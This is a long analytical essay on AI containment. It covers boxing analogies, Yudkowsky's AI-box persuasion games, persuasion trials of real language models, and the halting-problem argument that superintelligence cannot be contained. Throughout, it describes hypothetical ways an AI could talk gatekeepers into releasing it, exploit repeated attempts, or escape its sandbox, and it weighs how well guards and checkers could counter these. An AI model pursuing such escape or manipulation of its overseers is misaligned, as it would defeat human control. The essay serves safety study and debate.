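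The claim that any system people can observe can also affect them is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the system can affect them enough to be released. A prisoner's letter has some effect on the guard who reads it, but the guard usually keeps the door locked. Chalmers must also assume that something the AI could show its observers could make them open the box, and that the AI can work out what that is from the information it has. Both assumptions are plausible for a superintelligence that talks freely to people and has read their books. They are much less obvious for one that knows nothing about humans and gives very short answers, which is why some designers have tried to limit an AI's answers.

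Chalmers still supported using virtual worlds. He thought the prospects were better with early systems, and that a virtual world would probably give people at least an initial period to study them without handing over control. He considered this almost certainly safer than starting with AI systems that had bodies.

He also mentioned that people could slow down the simulation's clock. This partly answers Vinge, whose masters have to accept a million-to-one ratio in thinking speed, because the owners of a computer can choose how fast it runs. If they slow the AI to human speed, though, they lose much of what they wanted a fast AI for, and an AI with Vinge's strong superhumanity would still be better at thinking than they are.

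### Crime bosses in prison

*The El Chapo model of AI containment* (2023), a short essay, uses real prisoners instead of imaginary ones to answer people who wonder how software stuck inside a computer could do much damage. The mob boss Lucky Luciano controlled New York Harbor from his cell. Vincent Basciano ordered attacks on his enemies from prison. Joaquín Guzmán, the drug lord known as El Chapo, kept leading the Sinaloa cartel through other people, bribed nearly everyone in his Mexican prison and eventually escaped.

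These cases show that someone who can't leave a room can still do serious harm outside it. The men needed a way to send messages and people who would act on them, but not superhuman intelligence or a million-to-one advantage in speed.

But all three men were crime bosses before they went to prison. They already had money, loyal subordinates and a reputation for violence, and the guards knew that their threats were real. A newly built AI in a box has none of this. The essay's answer is a scenario, borrowed from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which companies let AI systems manage their finances, strategy and physical security because it raises the share price. Such an AI could bribe or threaten a worker, and use its first few loyalists to recruit more. That could happen, but the AI would get most of its power from its owners before anyone tried to contain it. The comparison is a better argument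 against giving an AI a crime boss's resources than for the claim that a box can't hold an AI without them. Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often prisons fail in this way, because most prisoners don't run criminal organisations.

The essay is more useful when it discusses access. El Chapo's prison let him talk to only a few people and kept him off the internet, and there was only one of him. In 2023 anyone online could start a conversation with an AI, the systems had been trained on almost the whole internet, and developers were releasing models that anyone could copy. titotal's objection about missing data is therefore weak against such an AI, which already has a great deal of data about people before it talks to its first gatekeeper.

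When the essay appeared, El Chapo was in a maximum-security prison in Colorado. The essay treats that level of security as the minimum for a dangerous AI. His imprisonment is also evidence that strict containment can hold a man who escaped from laxer prisons. However, the Colorado prison has a major advantage over Vinge's masters because it doesn't need its prisoner's advice.

### The cat and the emus

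In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski replied by imagining Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour, think of ways to persuade it, or give up physics and spend his career studying what motivates cats, but if the cat didn't want to go in, it wouldn't.

Cegłowski expected people to object that Hawking was disabled, but the disability is where the analogy is strongest, because a new AI would also have no body. It would sit on a server and have to talk to people to get anything done. With a big enough gap in intelligence, it might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. His next example was Einstein, whom he described as burly and muscular. Einstein could use force, but then his intelligence would be irrelevant and the cat would have a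 fair chance.

Groups of people don't necessarily do better. In Cegłowski's account of Australia's "Emu War" in the 1930s, the army hunted the birds with machine guns mounted on trucks. The emus avoided pitched battles, scattered, and won.

He also made two serious arguments that are stronger objections to Vinge. The first is that intelligence belongs to a civilisation as much as to a single mind. If Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. The second is that minds need experience, which takes time to acquire. An AI has to watch events that last seconds or longer and learn from people who talk at human speed, so much of its development would take place on a human timescale. Vinge's analogy starts with a prisoner who is already an educated adult and leaves out the time it took to become one.

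MIRI published a point-by-point *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Its reply to another sceptic, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees although human power has important limits, and that an AI would not have to be all-powerful to have the same advantage over humans. This applies to the animal examples too, since people who can't make a cat obey still decide where it lives and whether it sees a vet. In a closer parallel to containment, the animals would confine the humans, but the emus only won a campaign against the Australian army, and the cat only stayed out of Hawking's carrier.

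The cat is also unusually hard to persuade because it doesn't understand offers, such as a cure for a sick kitten. Human gatekeepers have language, plans and relatives with diseases, all of which an AI can use to persuade them. An AI that has learned from human writing also has much more information about people than Hawking could get about a cat.

Even so, Cegłowski is right that a more intelligent party can't always get a particular creature to do a particular thing. How reassuring this is depends on how many people the AI can approach. Hawking has to move one cat, but an AI on the open internet can keep trying people until one agrees to help. If each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is about 1% with ten people and 63% with a thousand.

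The desert island analogy is better than either animal analogy, and it holds for an AI that is cut off. But an AI that people consult is in contact with a civilisation that already has chip factories. The AI has to persuade or deceive somebody who can use them, as the humans do in Yudkowsky's story.

Cegłowski also supplied an argument for the other side. He said that people "can't even build a secure webcam", and that heavily audited software can contain crippling errors after years of use. He meant this to show that nobody could program a reliable moral code into a machine, but it also applies to the sandbox, which the same people would have to build.

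### What a comparison can settle

One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. Luciano's case refutes the rule that locked-up people are harmless, and the cat's refutes the rule that the cleverer party always wins. Neither gives the odds for a particular AI in a particular box, which depend on details such as what the AI knows about its keepers, what it can send out and how quickly they can pause it.

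Vinge's argument from speed is strongest when the AI already has everything it needs to work on the problem. If it can read the code of its own sandbox, thinking a million times faster could turn years of searching for flaws into minutes. Speed is therefore a greater threat to the software than to the gatekeeper, who still reads and considers each message at human speed, however quickly the AI wrote it. If the AI needs a fact about the outside world or a pair of hands, thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait.

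The argument from unlisted options depends on how good the defenders are at finding them. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its box has a way out. If the team would find an existing way out nine times in ten, an unsuccessful search should lower its estimate to about 9%. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. But a route may rely on facts nobody on the team knows, like the air conditioner in the 11th century. The search would then fail whether the route existed or not, so the estimate should stay at 50%. It shouldn't rise either, because being unable to list a superintelligence's options is no evidence that one of them works.

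## The AI-box experiment and the human gatekeeper

Vinge thought a prisoner confined to a house would talk their way out if they could think fast enough. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing a similar claim on volunteers. In his AI-box experiment, one person plays an AI on a sealed computer, and another plays a gatekeeper who has resolved not to release it. They exchange typed messages for a fixed minimum time, usually two hours. The person playing the AI wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out.

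The experiment came out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having. Someone would propose cutting an AI off from everything except a text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky would reply that a much smarter AI would talk the programmers into releasing it, and the other person would say they could always refuse. So he offered to play the AI himself and pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed.

### The rules

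For the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote a longer protocol. He says he had already followed its rules for the AI's player in both games.

Some of the rules make it harder for the AI player to win. They can't offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as $100 after the game, or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint or a limited internet connection, that doesn't count as a win either, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can be as illogical as they like, drop out of character, or refuse to be convinced.

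Other rules make the task easier for the AI's player. The gatekeeper has the power and the right to release the AI, and can't consult real friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say the AI has provided one, and both players must assume it has. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the test can skip ahead a week in one line of text. The AI's player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when testing the cure or reading the AI's source code.

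Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading about a gatekeeper's defeat and saying they wouldn't have fallen for it.

### The record

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell for $10, and the second that July against David McFadzean for $20. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won both. People then started offering him thousands of dollars to play, and he accepted three more games. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

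A LessWrong user called Tuxedage took up the game in 2013. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper, against a player called Fjoelsvider, and one as the AI, against SoundLogic. Tuxedage played the second game for $20, plus $40 for winning. So many people then wanted a game that Tuxedage took the two highest bidders. Both kept the AI in, according to *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. They had paid $300 each to play, with another $750 at stake if they lost. The games lasted two and a half hours and five hours. Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, but the posts account for only one win as the AI, along with three losses.

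LessWrong users have reported several other games. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes one that the AI player won. One reader replied that they would never have done what that gatekeeper did, which is the reaction Yudkowsky had expected. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch gave in to a player called Ra after about four hours. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* and *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* are accounts by AI players who lost. The gatekeeper in the latter game found it uninteresting.

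| Who played the AI | Games | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 5 | 3 |
| Tuxedage | 4 | 1 |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 |
| The AI's player in pinkgothic's account | 1 | 1 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 |
| The AI's players in the two other games | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 6 |

### What the games can show

If the players were honest, even one of the six releases is enough to refute the claim that nobody who had resolved to keep an AI in could be persuaded by text to let it out. The players were probably honest, since Yudkowsky's first two opponents let him publish their names, and outsiders who read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games confirmed that the players had kept to the rules.

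Gatekeepers lost six of these fourteen games (43%), but we can't estimate how often gatekeepers fail in general from that figure, because players chose their opponents and which games to write up. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to box an AI and couldn't imagine losing, though he relaxed it for the later, high-stakes games. Tuxedage chose opponents by how much they would pay. One commenter on Datawitch's post had "predictably" won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done the same without reporting it. Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

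There was no control group either, so it is hard to say what decided the games. Yudkowsky's losses came after the stakes rose. The money may have made the gatekeepers more determined, but they were also different people from the earlier gatekeepers, and he thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced they could resist a superhuman AI. With three games, the results could easily have been luck.

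The secrecy rule also prevents anyone outside a game from knowing whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a guard with a real AI. A gatekeeper might, for example, give in to make other people take the danger more seriously. One commenter suggested a sensible compromise, in which a trusted third party would read the log and answer a few questions about it, such as whether the gatekeeper had this motive.

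A gatekeeper in the game knows that releasing the AI will not hurt anyone. Datawitch had no money at stake and lives with Ra. Other readers of the post offered ten-to-one odds that they would hold out, staking at least $10,000 of their own money, and one predicted that nobody would take the bet. A guard who believed that a mistake could kill everyone would have a far stronger reason to refuse than any of these players.

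On the other hand, the AI in the game is just a human player with a keyboard and a few hours. An AI that was better than any human at persuasion could do whatever Yudkowsky did, so his wins are some evidence of what it could achieve, while his losses are hardly any evidence of its limits. The rule that lets the AI's player invent the facts also matters a lot. Alexei, one of the two high bidders who beat Tuxedage, had insisted on deciding the facts himself, and believed afterwards that he would have lost under the original rule. Real guards would be in his position if they could check the AI's claims independently, but closer to the original game if the AI could falsify its records.

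The players' forecasts were unreliable. Before their games, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the other high bidder gave less than 1%, while Tuxedage estimated 90% and 85%. Tuxedage lost both games, which would have had a 1.5% chance of happening if those estimates were right, although the 90% estimate came before the change in the rules. After winning, the gatekeepers still said that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether they were partly justifying the money they had spent.

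Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The results show that people are overconfident when they treat their inability to imagine a persuasive argument as proof that none exists.

### Putting a real AI in the AI's part

Researchers have since run controlled trials with thousands of participants to measure whether real AI systems can change people's opinions, answers and small decisions. None of these trials tested whether an AI could persuade someone to let it out of a box.

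In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues published one of the earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders, a debate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI systems in that experiment were more likely than human persuaders to increase agreement.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes an AI persuasive, covering 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

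Liu and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful. They chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

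Accuracy is more informative than those percentages, which include answers that people would have chosen anyway. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% when a human was trying to mislead them and 55.1% when Claude was. The quiz is closer to a gatekeeper's situation than most persuasion research, because the quiz takers had a reason to resist. But a gatekeeper knows from the start which answer to give, while the quiz takers had to work it out.

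The humans in that quiz were ordinary participants with a financial incentive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI against expert persuaders, and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

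| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13 to 14, depending on the analysis |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve by a statistically significant amount. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

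The AI's main advantage was apparently how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words in less than a second, while elite debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, persuasiveness was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true.

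This adds to Vinge's argument about speed. A gatekeeper doesn't read faster when the AI writes faster, but may still be more easily persuaded by 37 claims, roughly the unrestricted AI's average, than by 12, roughly the restricted AI's. This also suggests a simple precaution, since keepers can limit how much an AI writes and how quickly.

### From opinions to actions

A guard may come to like the idea of releasing an AI without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with an AI would lead people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the AI tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

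The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If guards respond the same way, the most worrying guard is one who already half believes that the AI should be free. An average effect on the public could understate the danger from that guard and overstate it for a colleague who thinks the idea is absurd.

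AI also raised more money than the professionals. In the fourth experiment of the trial against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

These are real actions, but they require little sacrifice and are socially respectable. Signing a petition breaks no rule, and a generous donor doesn't lose their job. To release the AI, a trained guard would have to disobey instructions, probably lie to colleagues, and risk their career and perhaps everyone's life. Nobody has measured how much of a 20-point effect would remain under those conditions.

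Results also vary with the subject and the country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI argued for a particular choice about public policy, investments or food supplements, while a control group read cards with similarly one-sided information. In the policy experiments, the AI changed more minds than the cards did. In the food supplement experiments, an AI that wasn't explicitly told to manipulate people strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did.

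Manipulation was not always the most effective method. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the AI's messages contained a manipulative technique when the researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they only gave it a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs or actions. An AI that looks less manipulative is therefore not necessarily less persuasive, which is a problem for a gatekeeper who relies on noticing the techniques.

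### Mind control or a ceiling

All of this falls far short of the HypnoDrones' total power over human minds. Even in the trial against experts, about half of the initial opponents did not become supporters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

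The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for a gatekeeper than for a democracy. An election campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, but an escaping AI may need its gatekeeper to stay persuaded for only a few minutes. SoundLogic, who released the AI in Tuxedage's game, decided after some thought that it had been the wrong choice, but with a real AI that might have been too late.

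A compulsory delay could help if people change their minds back quickly enough. Yudkowsky's rules allow a gatekeeper to ask for a week but not to spend it away from the AI, so the games provide little evidence about this. The trials don't answer the question either, because a follow-up after several months can't show how much of the effect remains the next morning.

The case for a ceiling on AI persuasion rests on the AI having lost most of its advantage when limited to human length and speed. An AI that understood people well enough to control them should have kept much of that advantage. People can absorb only so many claims, so writing even more may not help much. In the petition experiments, eight quite different strategies also produced similar effects, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points.

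But a plateau in the methods researchers have tried doesn't rule out better methods, and nobody has run these trials with a superintelligence. If persuasion has a ceiling, it is higher than the best humans have reached in this kind of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching, and in their main analysis every one fell below the AI average. Extra training for persuasion had already produced large gains in 2025. It is reasonable to expect AI to become more persuasive than this, but assuming that it could make anyone do anything is a large further step.

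### Many guards, many attempts

An AI that can keep trying to persuade a guard may get out even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the AI has about a 63% chance of getting out. At one attempt each working day, 100 attempts would take less than five months.

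If each attempt to persuade a guard independently had a 1% chance of success, an AI would have about a 10% chance of getting out within 10 attempts and about a 95% chance within 300. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 5%, its keepers would need guards who gave in only about once in 2,000 attempts. An experiment on a few dozen volunteers could not show that guards were that reliable.

Adding guards can raise or lower the risk of release, depending on how many of them must agree to it. If any one of ten guards can release the AI and each has a 1% chance of giving in, the risk is about 10%. If two guards must agree and their decisions are independent, the risk is one in 10,000 for each attempt, or about 1% over 100 attempts. Yudkowsky suggested games with committees as a variation, but left them for others to run. He also pointed out that a real AI might persuade a night janitor with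 a phone, so more people may be able to release it than are assigned to guard it.

But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because people differ in how easy they are to persuade. If one guard in a hundred always gives in and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but trying the same guard a hundred times gives the AI only a 1% chance. Trying a hundred different guards chosen at random brings it back to 63%.

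Guards may also share a weakness, especially if they had the same training. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has an argument that works on all of them, and that otherwise nothing works on any of them. The risk is then 1% whether the AI makes one attempt or a hundred. Adding a second guard doesn't reduce it, because an argument that persuades the first will also persuade the second.

Experience can help either the guard or the AI. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. After quiz takers had apparently seen through one of its attempts to mislead them, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders didn't lose trust in a similar way. A guard who catches an AI lying may therefore be harder to persuade next time. The AI may also learn, if its keepers let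 it remember which arguments failed.

A failed attempt can also be the last one. Suppose again that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but that the guard reports half of the failures and the keepers shut the AI down at the first report. The AI's chance of ever getting out falls to about 2%, however many attempts it would otherwise make. Most training could not reduce the risk nearly as much, but reporting works only if the guard notices that the AI is trying to persuade them. In the trial against experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied to them.

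## The proof that no program can check every AI for harm

A gatekeeper's job would be easier if a computer program could examine an AI and determine whether releasing it would hurt anyone. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a 1936 result by Alan Turing to prove that no program can do this correctly for every AI. The proof is correct, but it establishes much less than the title claims.

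### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts to ten, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never.

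Turing proved that there is no such method. In a modern version of his argument, suppose somebody has written a program called Halts that always gives the right answer in a finite time. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input. Contrary uses Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. If the answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

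Now the programmer gives Contrary its own code. Contrary does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong. So no program can always predict correctly whether a program will halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halts to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up the prediction and does the opposite.

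People can still work out whether many programs will eventually stop. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes attempts to do this for Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short list of rules and have unlimited memory. In 2024 a team made up mostly of amateurs settled the question for every machine with five rules. The longest-running one that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. One six-rule machine stops only after a number of steps too large to write in ordinary notation. Another, called Antihydra, almost certainly never stops, but as of August 2025 nobody had proved it.

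### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a superintelligent machine that runs a program R on an input D, a description of the state of the world, and then acts on the result. They call the machine containable if some control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether running R on D would harm humans. They assume a precise definition of harm, which makes the checker's task easier than it would be in reality.

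The proof that this checker is impossible has five steps.

1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it is a computation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
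4. Run Harm on HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker exists.

For example, T could search for a contradiction in standard set theory, the axioms on which most of modern mathematics rests. It would go through every possible proof in turn and stop if it found a proof that 0 = 1. HaltHarm would then hurt people only if set theory contradicts itself. Nearly all mathematicians think it doesn't. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that if the axioms are consistent, nobody can use them alone to prove that they are. In that case, nobody can use them alone to prove that this program is harmless either.

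Such a program can be small. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a Turing machine with 7,910 rules, and set theory cannot settle whether it halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432 rules by August 2025 and 215 by 21 October 2026. ChatGPT helped design some of the recent machines, and Claude helped write computer-checked proofs for them.

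### What the theorem rules out

The theorem means that every checker gets at least one program wrong or never finishes checking it. It doesn't mean that some program makes every checker fail, because for any single program, either a trivial checker that always prints "harmless" or one that always prints "harmful" is right, and the hard part is knowing which.

Every checker must fail on infinitely many programs. If a checker failed on only ten, its developers could add a list of the ten right answers and have a perfect checker, which the theorem proves impossible. But the programs a checker fails on could all be ones that nobody would ever want to run.

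The paper's set-up also undermines its title. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can perfectly contain a superintelligence while testing it, then ask whether the tests could guarantee that it is safe to release. The proof also relies on isolation in step 3, where T is harmless because it is cut off from the world. So the theorem is about the decision to release an AI. The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* could not have had a checker that was right about every possible AI, but the proof does not show that they couldn't have kept theirs locked up.

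The claim became more cautious over time. In the 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the abstract called containment impossible in principle. By 2021 the claim covered only "total containment", and the paper acknowledged that approximate methods might make the checker's error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

The press release was less cautious. The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute where two of the researchers worked, titled it *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Iyad Rahwan, one of the two, said in the release that people might not know whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. That would be a serious problem if the AI were already running freely, but if the AI stays switched off until the checker approves it, a checker that never finishes only causes a delay.

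### Checkers that may refuse

A checker can make two kinds of mistake: approving a harmful program and rejecting a harmless one. The theorem shows that no checker can finish on every program and always avoid both. But a checker can still avoid the more dangerous mistake, approving a harmful program. It could do this by rejecting everything or, more usefully, by approving a program only if it found a proof of safety within a week. The second checker would reject the program that searches set theory for a contradiction, but losing that program would matter little.

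The positive error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe therefore need not mean a positive risk of harm, because all the errors could be unnecessary refusals. Their definition of "containable" excludes this solution by requiring the control strategy to allow every harmless action. That requirement makes sense for someone who wants all the benefits of a superintelligence, but people normally consider an AI contained if it can't do harm, even if some of its harmless actions are blocked too.

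The strongest objection to a cautious checker is that it might reject every useful AI. A superintelligence that advised governments could affect people in countless ways, and proving it harmless would require an exact definition of harm and a very accurate model of the world. If no useful AI ever passed, its developers or their competitors would be tempted to run one without a proof. This objection is serious, but it concerns practical difficulties and incentives. Turing's theorem doesn't establish how many useful AI systems a cautious checker would reject.

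### Finite machines and very long checks

Unlike a Turing machine, a real computer has limited memory. With M bits of memory, it can be in at most 2ᴹ states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle settle the question by following it for 2ᴹ steps.

Melo and colleagues reply that this is of little use unless the number of states is manageable. They contrast 2⁸⁰ states with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A machine that checked a billion billion states a second would get through 2⁸⁰ in two weeks. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ has more than 300,000 digits, and just 125 kilobytes of memory has that many possible states. An exhaustive check is therefore hopeless in practice for computers of any ordinary size, even though it is possible in theory.

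A deadline helps more, because if the keepers always cut an AI off after a thousand steps, the checker only has to work out what happens in those steps. But a version of Turing's argument shows that no general method can always predict a program's result much faster than running it. The checker also has to predict how the world would respond. Simulating a conversation means simulating the person as well as the AI, and nobody knows how to simulate a person accurately.

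Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from how hard tiny machines are to analyse. When they published in 2021, about 40 five-rule machines were still unresolved, and the team thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder to check than these. Researchers have since settled the five-rule machines, but the same difficulty remains with six-rule machines.

A program's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. A program with a million lines that each print one word is easy to understand, while Antihydra, which has only six rules, is extraordinarily hard to predict. Whether an AI has to be that hard to predict depends partly on how people build it.

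### Building an AI that people can check

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point soon after the paper appeared, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER notes that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, have even shown that an operating system was implemented correctly. Developers can write a program that they know how to check, so they don't have to check arbitrary ones.

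Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this approach in their paper. Formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used to schedule trains. They thought a superintelligence would need to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world, because otherwise it couldn't help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

CSER replied that an AI that could run any program wouldn't necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with a pencil and enough paper could carry out any computation too, but people choose their calculations for a reason. Designers could also build an AI that didn't run arbitrary subroutines.

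This is a good answer to the theorem. A computer could run every program ever written and still be harmless if the results had no effect on anything outside it. The theorem applies only when the result of an arbitrary computation can decide whether the AI does harm. But AI agents that work more independently write and run their own code and act on the results, so this restriction would make them much less useful. CSER also accepts that a complex AI may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

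The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument, which Fox (2024) quotes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. If people were simply given a highly intelligent machine and had to work out how to control it, Russell wrote, "we would be toast". Fortunately, they can decide what goes into the machine. Fox worries that this advantage is disappearing, because many modern AI models are black boxes that might as well have come from outer space. Developers train these models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training doesn't automatically give them a design they can check. This is a stronger practical objection to CSER than anything in the theorem.

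As Melo and colleagues point out, a standard neural network carries out a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, so the halting problem is not an obstacle to checking it. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle test it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs. The answer is therefore decidable, but even for a 1,000-bit message, about 125 characters long, there are roughly 10³⁰¹ possibilities, which is too many to test.

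Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties and guaranteeing that the whole system halts. In one of their designs, a filter examines each output and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. Because the filter acts only after the AI has produced an answer, it doesn't have to predict what the AI will do. This works for any AI that is certain to halt, but it requires a filter that recognises harmful answers, and Melo and colleagues call writing one the main difficulty.

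Agents complicate this because they run a model repeatedly in a loop, and the loop may never end. A step counter can force it to stop. Melo and colleagues also suggest making time costly to the AI, with a goal of the form

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it exceeds every possible reward. The step counter is the safer of these two methods because it works whatever the AI wants. The rising cost gives an AI a reason to stop only if it really has this goal, which is one of the things that a checker would need to establish.

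Neither method undoes harm that the AI has already done. An agent with enough access could also start another program that keeps running after the agent stops. Melo and colleagues' guarantee makes it possible in principle to check whether an AI is aligned, but they don't claim to have solved alignment. A developer could just as easily build a misaligned AI that always halts.

### What a machine does on the way to its answer

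Fox also disputes the theorem itself. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to a class of questions about programs. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on the output a program gives for each input. No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

Fox calls these properties "semantic" and contrasts them with "syntactic" ones, which also depend on how a machine does its work. The number of rules in a Turing machine is syntactic, and anyone can check it by counting the rules.

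In Fox's view, containment is syntactic too. Suppose two machines always give the same harmless answers, but one writes a dangerous secret in its memory and then erases it. Somebody watching the memory could read the secret, so that machine isn't properly contained. Rice's theorem therefore can't settle whether a program could check every machine for containment. Fox accepts that the theorem would settle the question if containment depended only on outputs.

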